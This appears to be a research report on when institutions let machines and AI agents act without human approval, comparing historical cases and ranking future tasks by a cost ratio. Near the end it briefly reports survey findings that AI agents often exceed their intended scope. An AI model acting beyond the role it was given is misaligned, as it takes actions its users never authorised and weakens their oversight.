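*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale, dating from the 1970s, for how a person and a computer share a decision. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Delegated authority, as this report defines it, starts at level 6.

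Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sentry gun may detect and follow a person without human help, yet require a password before it fires. A clear signal mostly makes the first two functions easier to automate. Lack of time affects the last two, because even a perfect analysis is useless if the rocket arrives before an operator approves the response.

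The need for speed explains why vehicle defences, card payments and the braking of a driverless taxi are automated, including in cases where the signal is poor. It doesn't explain the autonomy of the eye-screening software, the Australian welfare debt system or the coding agents, because their decisions could have waited for a person.

Urgency can also be a result of automation. In 2005 a small order on the New York Stock Exchange took ten seconds, which was acceptable until customers could easily send it to a faster market. People became too slow for trading partly because machines took over, so the speed of trading today is not enough to show that human slowness caused the automation.

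### Mistakes that are cheap, or that someone else pays for

Another explanation is that institutions start with tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo. This would explain why Waymo offered rides on city streets before freeways, and why coding agents edit working copies freely while people still approve many releases.

The harm that matters to an institution is the harm it has to bear. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm that bears only a fraction of the damage from its mistakes will spend too little on checking, and that its effort falls toward zero as that fraction does. This answers the objection that armies were among the first to let machines act alone, even though nobody can undo an explosion.

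Suppose a wrong action does 10,000 units of harm, a review costs 1 unit and nothing is lost by waiting. An institution that bears all the harm should let a machine act alone only if its precision is above 99.99 percent. One that bears only a tenth of the harm will accept 99.9 percent, which allows ten times as many mistakes. Landmines and the Australian debts fit this pattern.

The same split can occur between a worker and an employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. In its example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 10 percent of 14, or 1.4, by delegating unchecked. If doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort, a worker who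 is bad at spotting the AI's errors should delegate everything. For the employer, success is worth 26 more than failure, so the loss is 2.6. The employer also values the saved effort at less than a third of what it is worth to the worker, and in this example always loses from unchecked delegation.

Huang and colleagues also show that the change is sudden. A worker whose effort is 1.3 delegates nothing, while one at 1.5 delegates everything. If real workers behave like this, small improvements in a tool could move many decisions to machines at once, even if the signal stays the same and no one officially approves the shift.

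### The reviewer's time

Organisations may simply automate where people are expensive or scarce, as with the Australian welfare backlog and the clinics that had no eye specialist.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same tradeoff for AI agents, where an owner who lets an agent take more kinds of action spends less on monitoring but accepts more losses from actions the owner would not have chosen.

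Cheap labour doesn't always favour human control, though, because a worker's effort depends on who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must give the final say to either a worker or an AI. If the AI usually decides, the worker has little reason to investigate and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

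Suppose the AI finds the best option for the organisation half the time. The worker's favourite option is worth 90 percent as much to the organisation as the best one, and the worker values the AI's choice half as much as that favourite. Under one simple assumption about how much the worker dislikes effort, the worker finds the facts half the time if the AI has the final say and three-quarters of the time if the worker does. The organisation gets 72.5 percent of the best possible result with the AI in charge and 80 percent with the worker in charge. If the AI finds the best option 90 percent of the time, the organisation does slightly better with the AI in charge, getting 90.9 percent rather than 90 percent.

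This model gives the hypothesis some support, because a machine that is right often enough should eventually take over. But an organisation may rationally leave a person in charge to keep them paying attention, even when the machine would do better on many decisions. Anyone relying on a record of who had authority would then underestimate how well the machine could read its signal.

Requiring human review may also lead to worse decisions than leaving the person out if the reviewer's aims differ from the organisation's, as Xu (2024) finds in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. For example, a hiring manager who sees a fair ranking of applicants might use the final say to favour a friend.

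### What the law adds

The strongest version of the legal explanation is that machines act alone when the law lets them, and that the law depends more on politics than on how clear the target signal is. The New York exchange and Europe's limits on automated decisions both fit this explanation.

But legal permission is often the last step in a process that the other factors start. The regulators of the eye software and of Waymo both responded to evidence about the machines' mistakes, so treating law as a rival cause in these cases would hide the signal's role. Law is a separate cause where lawmakers would refuse permission however well the machine performed, as in the proposed ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

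The best evidence would come from places that regulate the same machine differently. If two states with similar roads license the same driverless taxi five years apart, the delay can't come from what its sensors detect.

### Ten cases compared

Ten of the cases give a rough idea of how these explanations compare. Each score is a judgment:

- **Clear signal:** does a match usually mean that the object is a legitimate one?
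- **Checkable result:** can someone soon tell, at little cost, whether the action was right?
- **Need for speed:** would waiting for a person defeat the purpose?
- **Reversibility:** how cheaply can someone undo a mistake?
- **Harm:** how bad is one typical mistake, no matter who suffers it?

| Task | Routine unsupervised action since | Clear signal | Checkable result | Need for speed | Reversibility | Harm |
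|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | 1862 | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
| Small share orders | Late 1960s | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Vehicle defences | 1978 | High | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Implanted defibrillator | 1985 | High | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Harpy | About 1990 | High | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Declining suspected card fraud | 1990s | Low | Medium | High | High | Low |
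| Australian welfare debts | 2016 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Driverless taxis | 2020 | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Coding agents in a working copy | 2025 | Medium | High | Low | High | Low |
| Sentry guns | Not yet | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

Law and labour costs are missing because it is hard to score how permissive the law was without looking at whether it permitted the machine, and because there are no comparable figures for the cost of review.

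We can test a factor by checking, for every pair of tasks with different scores, whether the task with the more favourable score came first. For harm, a lower score is more favourable. A factor unrelated to the order would predict it correctly about half the time.

| Factor | Pairs in the expected order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| Need for speed | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| Checkable result | 16 of 29 | 55% |
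| Low harm | 18 of 33 | 55% |
| Reversibility | 11 of 28 | 39% |

Signal clarity and speed order the cases equally well, with eight failures each. Five of the failures for clarity involve the mine, and five of those for speed involve share orders. The premise that no other factor regularly reverses the order set by clear signals therefore depends heavily on whether the mine counts. If it does, there are too many reversals for the strong version of the hypothesis to hold.

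As in the comparison of weapons, tasks with clear signals may have been automated first partly because the technology for them was ready first. Machines could track a rocket long before they could interpret a street scene. Separating the effect of clear signals from that of available technology would require knowing when each machine first became reliable, and no such record exists for most of these tasks.

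Checkable results may explain future cases better than they explain these. Verifier's law is about trained AI, and most of these machines, such as landmines, follow rules that people wrote.

Reversibility predicts worse than chance partly because four of the ten cases are weapons, and three of those became autonomous early. A table with more office software would probably give a different result.

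Some factors are nearly impossible to tell apart in these cases. Harm and reversibility are the hardest pair to separate, because a task that scores higher than another on reversibility never also scores higher on harm. Signal clarity and checkable results get the same score in six of the ten cases, and only the Harpy and the taxis score high on one and low on the other. Signal clarity and speed are easier to separate overall, but not for vehicle defences and defibrillators, which score high on both.

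### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Removing a single case can break the tie. Without the mine, clear signals get 21 of 24 pairs right and speed gets 16. Without the share orders, clear signals get 16 of 23 right and speed gets 20. Someone who preferred clear signals could reasonably leave out the mine because a mine doesn't identify anything, and someone who preferred speed could reasonably leave out the share orders because an exchange only matches orders that other people have decided to place.

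The dates are also debatable. The Pacific Coast exchange automated small orders in the late 1960s, but New York didn't follow until 2006. Using the New York date would raise the share for speed to about 85 percent and lower the share for clear signals to 69 percent.

With only ten cases, even 72 percent could be luck. If the dates were shuffled at random, a given factor would do at least this well about one time in ten, and the chance that at least one of the five factors would is higher.

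Hindsight also affects the scores, because a machine's signal tends to look clear once the machine works reliably. A scorer who knows that taxis now drive themselves may rate a street as less confusing than an engineer would have in 2009. However, the low score for taxis may understate how clear their signal was, because Waymo's sensors and maps had removed much of the ambiguity by 2020. If that score were raised to medium, clear signals would account for 22 of 32 pairs, or 69 percent, which would put speed slightly ahead.

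The most serious problem is how cases get noticed. People write about machines that were first, killed someone or caused a scandal. If an institution considers automating a task but leaves it to its staff, there is rarely a date on record, and only one of the ten cases here is still awaiting permission. Breast screening and suspicious activity reports could have been two more such cases, and each would have added pairs on which to test every factor.

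A better test would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as Boulanin and Verbruggen's 154 military systems or the medical devices that American regulators have authorised. People who didn't know the dates could score each system, using measured error rates where they exist. The list should also include machines that worked in trials but never received permission to act alone, to help distinguish capability from authority.

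## Where AI agents may get unsupervised control next

Someone who already knows how ten cases turned out can choose and score them to fit a theory. Forecasting is a harder test because the outcomes are not yet known. The rule for acting without review can be used to make forecasts because it compares the loss from leaving a machine unchecked with the loss from asking a person.

### A forecasting procedure

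1. Choose one specific action. Approving a welfare claim and refusing one need separate estimates.
2. Estimate the machine's precision, the cost of a wrong action, the cost of review and the loss from delay. If people can undo a mistake, count only the harm that remains and the cost of undoing it.
3. Divide the average loss with review by the average loss without it:

(cost of review + precision × loss from delay) ÷ ((1 − precision) × cost of a wrong action)

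4. Check whether the law requires a person to decide.
5. Rank the actions by this ratio, and move any that the law reserves for people to the bottom.

If the ratio is above 1, letting the agent act alone is better than requiring approval, and the higher the ratio, the sooner people should stop requiring approval. A clear signal raises the ratio only by improving precision. Speed, stakes and reversibility affect the other terms, so the procedure combines the hypothesis with its rivals. The hypothesis is true only if precision usually determines the order in which tasks become autonomous.

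A forecaster should write the estimates down before looking up who has authority. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) gives similar advice to companies considering an agent. They should commit to a target in advance, such as cutting hospital discharge delays by 20 percent, because otherwise no result could show that the agent was a bad idea. Its criteria for a suitable task include checks that catch trouble early and actions that people can reverse. Both are closer to the rival explanations than to signal clarity.

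### What it would have predicted in 1990 and 2015

Each prediction below is a rough judgment of whether the ratio would have been above or below 1, given what people knew at the time. The 1990 predictions cover the period up to 2015, and the 2015 predictions cover the period up to late 2026.

| Made in | Task | Prediction | Outcome | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Executing small orders in New York | Machine | Machine, from about 2000 | Yes |
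| 1990 | Declining suspected card fraud | Machine | Machine, from the 1990s | Yes |
| 1990 | Choosing which tank to attack | Person | Machine, in Britain's Brimstone | No |
| 1990 | Firing a sentry gun at people | Person | Person | Yes |
| 1990 | Reporting suspected money laundering | Person | Person | Yes |
| 1990 | Driving a taxi | Person | Person | Yes |
| 2015 | Screening photographs of the retina | Machine | Machine, from 2018 | Yes |
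| 2015 | Editing a working copy of a program | Machine | Machine, from 2025 | Yes |
| 2015 | Driving a taxi | Person | Machine, from 2020 | No |
| 2015 | Raising welfare debts | Person | Machine in Australia, 2016–2019 | No |
| 2015 | Reading mammograms | Person | Person | Yes |
| 2015 | Firing a sentry gun at people | Person | Person | Yes |
| 2015 | Reporting suspected money laundering | Person | Person | Yes |

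The procedure gets 10 of 13 cases right, while predicting no change every time would have got 6. But hindsight probably helped with the estimates, and two of the easy successes are counted twice. The procedure predicted only four of the seven tasks that machines took over. It was also poor at timing. A forecaster using it in 1990 would have expected the New York exchange to automate small orders within a few years, but the exchange started with a trial about ten years later and extended automatic execution to larger orders only in 2006.

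In all three errors, the procedure predicted that a person would stay in charge, but a machine took over. British crews made Brimstone's mistakes less likely by choosing where it searched. Waymo made its cars far more reliable than most people in 2015 would have assumed, and a human driver was expensive. In Australia, the department bore little of the harm from false debts. Some tasks near the bottom of a new ranking may therefore lose their human reviewers earlier than the ratio suggests.

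### Eight tasks ranked

Every number in this table is an assumption except the first precision figure, which Microsoft reports. The costs are in dollars and include harm to everyone affected.

| Action | Precision | Wrong action | Review | Delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a hacked laptop off from the network | 99% | 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Adjusting a power station's output | 99% | 100 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
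| Buying one online advertisement | 50% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Installing a security patch | 97% | 500 | 30 | 200 | 15 |
| Paying a small refund | 95% | 30 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Paying a simple insurance claim | 92% | 300 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Refusing a welfare claim | 90% | 6,000 | 40 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Rejecting a job applicant | 80% | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.025 |

The exact ratios mean little, but the groups are fairly stable. Changing any one dollar amount tenfold leaves the first four actions above 1 and the last two below it. Refunds and insurance claims could end up above or below 1.

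Machines already do the second and third tasks alone, though most of them are conventional programs. Grid software adjusts power stations every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand, while human operators make larger decisions, such as how to restore power after a blackout. Online advertising auctions last about a tenth of a second, so software bids for each space within a budget a person sets. The signal is poor because nobody knows whether the viewer will buy anything, but a wasted bid costs a fraction of a cent.

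### Isolating a hacked laptop

Microsoft's security software, Defender, can isolate a compromised computer without an analyst's approval. It blocks the computer's network connections, except those to security services and any that the customer has exempted. In an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, an employee opened a malicious file, and two detection engines raised alarms within the same second. The software took 102 seconds to compare the evidence and choose isolation, then 26 seconds to carry it out. Isolation ends automatically after a time, and analysts can lift it sooner.

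Microsoft says Defender isolates a device only when its confidence is high enough to maintain 99 percent precision. Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, that an analyst's check costs $25, and that a real attack does an average of $5,000 in extra damage before the analyst checks it.

- Without review, the average loss is 1% × $200 = $2.
- With review, it is $25 + 99% × $5,000 = $4,975.

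On these figures, Defender should act alone even if only 4 percent of its isolations were correct, because the assumed damage from waiting is so large.

For ordinary security alerts, however, an analyst should look before a laptop is isolated. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1 percent of alerts related to companies' use of AI were noise and 5.8 percent were genuine risks. Most genuine risks are less urgent than an attack in progress, so suppose waiting for review costs $500 when the risk is genuine. Isolating a laptop after every such alert would then lose an average of $188 per alert, compared with $54 if an analyst reviewed each one first.

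The stakes can also reverse the answer. If the machine were a bank's payment server, wrongly isolating it might cost $1 million. The average loss would then be $10,000 without review, about twice the loss with it. Microsoft currently offers automatic isolation for workstations, which fits this reasoning, though it may also have had technical reasons.

The security company ExtraHop found that 68 percent of cyber threat detections still need a person to resolve them, as cited in Woollacott's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (2026). That may change soon, since 91 percent of security practitioners in one survey planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027, according to *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive.

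### Patches and the case for waiting

Most programs rely on components that other people write and update. When a new version of a component comes out, GitHub's Dependabot proposes the update, which a project can merge by hand or automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found automatic merging in about 14 percent of them. The study counted only GitHub's own automatic merging, so the true share is higher. But some of the projects that merge automatically may still require a person's approval first.

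Reviewers seldom reject proposals from some of these bots. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that reviewers in one community of scientific programmers merged 98.5 percent of updates from a bot called Renovate but only 72.1 percent of Dependabot's. They could probably stop reading most of Renovate's updates. The few they would have rejected may still matter, because many faulty updates look fine until someone runs them. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) cites a study of 1,519 changes that broke other programs, in which 68 percent changed a component's behaviour but not its visible interface. Only good tests would catch those changes, and most projects lack such tests.

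Delaying a security patch is becoming more dangerous, because the patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had described an AI system that turned patches into working attacks without human involvement. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that projects using Java components adopted updates after 9 days when bots proposed them and after 89 when developers did. Part of the gap may be because bots propose the easier updates. But even nine days could be too long if an attacker needs only hours.

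Routine updates have the opposite problem. In March 2026 attackers took over an account and published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript component. They came from the usual place under the usual name, so a machine that identified them correctly would still have installed a program that let the attackers control the computer. If one release in 5,000 were malicious and installing it cost $100,000, that would add $20 to the average loss per update, more than the $15 from ordinary faults in the table.

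A reviewer who only glances at the version number wouldn't catch such a fake either. GitHub later made Dependabot wait three days by default before proposing a routine update, which gives other people time to discover the attack. The delay doesn't apply to security updates. So waiting can replace a person's approval when an update isn't urgent.

Writing a patch is harder than installing one. When researchers tried AI-written patches for six known flaws, many failed or changed how the program behaved, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. GitHub's repair agent reruns security checks and tests by itself, but customers decide what to merge, a GitHub manager told Zorz (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Autofix*. The interviewer pointed out that an agent might open 2,000 proposals overnight. At $30 each, reviewing them would cost $60,000, which would give a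 company a strong reason to merge the simplest ones without review.

### Refunds, invoices and insurance claims

Retailers have long let conventional software pay small refunds, but they are more cautious with AI agents. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a survey in which 90 percent of retailers and every wholesale firm let agents look things up but not act. An agent and a conventional program can read the same order record, so an unclear signal is unlikely to be the main reason for this caution. Retailers may worry that a customer could talk an agent into a refund, which is much harder with a fixed rule.

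An invoice can match the order and the delivery record perfectly and still be unsafe to pay, because a fraudster may have replaced the supplier's bank details. If 99 percent of payments on matching invoices are right, a review costs $10 and recovering a wrong payment from a regular supplier costs $500, the ratio of review cost to expected loss is 2. The ratio falls to 0.2 if the payment goes to a fraudster and the company permanently loses $5,000.

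Insurers were early to automate simple payments. In December 2016, software at the American insurer Lemonade paid a claim for a stolen coat in three seconds. But Lemonade has said it doesn't let AI reject claims. Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or other qualified professional make any decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Decisions to pay or refuse a claim may rest on the same evidence, but a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment.

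### Refusing a welfare claim

Suppose software is right about 90 percent of the claims it would refuse. A wrong refusal costs the claimant $6,000 in debt, missed rent and the effort of appealing. A caseworker's review costs $40, and a refusal can wait for that review.

- Without review, the average loss is 10% × $6,000 = $600.
- With review, it is $40.

The software would need a precision above 99.3 percent to act alone. It could approve claims alone with a lower precision. Suppose 97 percent of approvals are right, a wrong one costs $2,000, and each correct one that waits for a caseworker costs the claimant $300 in hardship. The average loss per approval is $60 without review and $331 with it, so software should approve claims alone and pass the others to a person. Some Swedish municipalities have let software decide routine applications for financial support since the late 2010s.

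The ranking of refusals depends on whose losses count. If the agency counts only its own expense, perhaps $300 to handle a complaint, the average loss without review falls to $30, and the software should refuse claims on its own. Similarly, wrongly rejecting a good job applicant may cost that person $1,000 but cost an employer with hundreds of other applicants only $20. Counting only the employer's loss raises the ratio from 0.025 to 1.25.

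Laws that limit automated decisions, such as Europe's, are therefore likely to matter most for these two tasks. It can be hard to tell whether employers follow such laws. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, says he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

The ranking suggests that by the end of 2028 most large companies will let agents isolate laptops and install security patches on ordinary computers without approval. Small refunds and simple insurance payments should follow, probably under a fixed limit per payment. Refusing welfare claims and rejecting job applicants will probably still require a person wherever the law holds institutions liable for the resulting harm.

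### Comparisons that could settle the question

Several of these tasks closely resemble another task that has a similar signal but different stakes or urgency. If signal clarity decides the order, both tasks in each pair should become autonomous at about the same time.

| Pair | What differs | Which is ahead in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop or a server | Harm | Laptop |
| Installing a security patch or a routine update | Urgency | Security patch, in GitHub's default timing |
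| Paying or refusing an insurance claim | Harm and law | Paying |
| Refund by a fixed program or an AI agent | Predictability of the machine | Fixed program |

All four pairs support explanations other than clarity, but they are a weak test of it because the signal is much the same within each pair. Comparing advertising with invoices is a fairer test. If clarity mattered most, we would expect software to pay matched invoices on its own before it bought advertisements. If speed and low stakes mattered most, we would expect the reverse. Software has been buying advertisements one at a time since about 2009, and many companies still have someone approve invoices.

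The best future test may also come from invoices. Belgium has required most businesses to send each other structured electronic invoices since January 2026, and other European countries are introducing similar rules on different dates. A scanned invoice and an electronic one can be for the same amount, from the same company, with the same deadline, but a computer reads the electronic one without error. If companies let agents pay electronic invoices before scanned ones, and countries that switch earlier also delegate earlier, that would be real evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis. If nothing changes for several years, an ambiguous signal was probably not what held companies back.

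### Surveys and published forecasts

Surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of how much authority agents have. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49 percent can audit everything their agents do. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. These results are compatible with the caution PYMNTS found among retailers and wholesalers, because an organisation with one unsupervised agent that sorts email would count as letting agents act alone.

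*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of organisations that deploy agents. VentureBeat asked them whether they let agents change live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to.

| Position | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it or are preparing to | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human review | 20% | 42% |

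In August, 32 percent already allowed it for certain low-risk agents or changes. The surveys covered different, self-selected groups, and the second had only 140 respondents, so the real fall may be smaller. But the fall also appeared among people with the final say over buying AI.

Permission fell even though better agents should have raised the ratio. Organisations may have been overestimating precision. Of those that test AI before release, 61 percent had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The survey doesn't establish that these failures caused the fall in permission.

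Forecasters also expect gradual and uneven progress. In June 2025 the consultancy Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15 percent of everyday work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024, but that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner later predicted that 70 percent of security operations centres would try AI agents and only 15 percent would see results, as reported in Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026). Catalini and colleagues predict a widening gap between what agents can do and what people have the resources to check. None of these forecasts ranks specific tasks, so we can't use them to test whether the procedure does better.

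### Signs that authority has moved

Default settings are among the easiest signs to track. Microsoft recommends that customers let Defender handle threats automatically, and even at the "semi" automatic level Defender can contain an attack without approval. Changing the default in a widely used product from "ask first" to "act" could affect thousands of organisations in a day. However, a default shows what the supplier prefers, and some customers will have changed it.

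Insurance terms show how insurers, who have money at stake, judge the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If insurers begin to cover unsupervised refunds but exclude unsupervised hiring decisions, they will have ranked the two by risk. Regulators' approvals are slower but clearer, because they usually state whether a person must confirm each result.

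The most direct measure of unsupervised control is the share of actions that no person approves, as in Anthropic's study of tool calls. This measure would be more useful if several companies published it by task every year, using the same definitions. Researchers could also score the code that connects a model to its tools, as *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes, without running the agent. This would detect a missing approval step, but not a reviewer who approves everything.

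### Permission by account

One objection to this approach is that general-purpose agents may receive authority per user or account rather than per task. Someone who connects an agent to their email, calendar and bank could let it act in all three at once. Sorting newsletters and sending $5,000 would then become autonomous on the same day, and the ranking would not predict the order in which tasks become autonomous.

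The way people design agents gives this some support. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from capability, and describes five roles for the user, from operator to observer. A developer could give the user the same role in everything an agent does. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion over a wider range of tasks. A person who asks an agent to "sort out my trip" has not separately decided whether it may cancel a hotel. Broad access can also lead to unwanted actions. In a survey reported in Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026), 65 percent of enterprises had seen agents exceed their intended role.

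But people's willingness to delegate depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 possible uses for agents. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work, and many wanted the agent to do most of a task while they kept the final decision. Concern that automation would make an activity less fulfilling also reduced their willingness to delegate it, and the forecasting procedure leaves this concern out. Wheeler and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

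Exceptions also make financial sense. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month in someone's accounts. For 999 of them, the expected loss from acting unchecked averages one cent, or about $10 in total. The other is a large transfer with a 5 percent chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of $100. Asking the person to approve that transfer would take a minute and remove about 90 percent of the expected loss. The most likely arrangement is therefore broad permission with a short list of actions that still need approval. In that case, forecasters should watch the order in which users and suppliers remove actions from the list.
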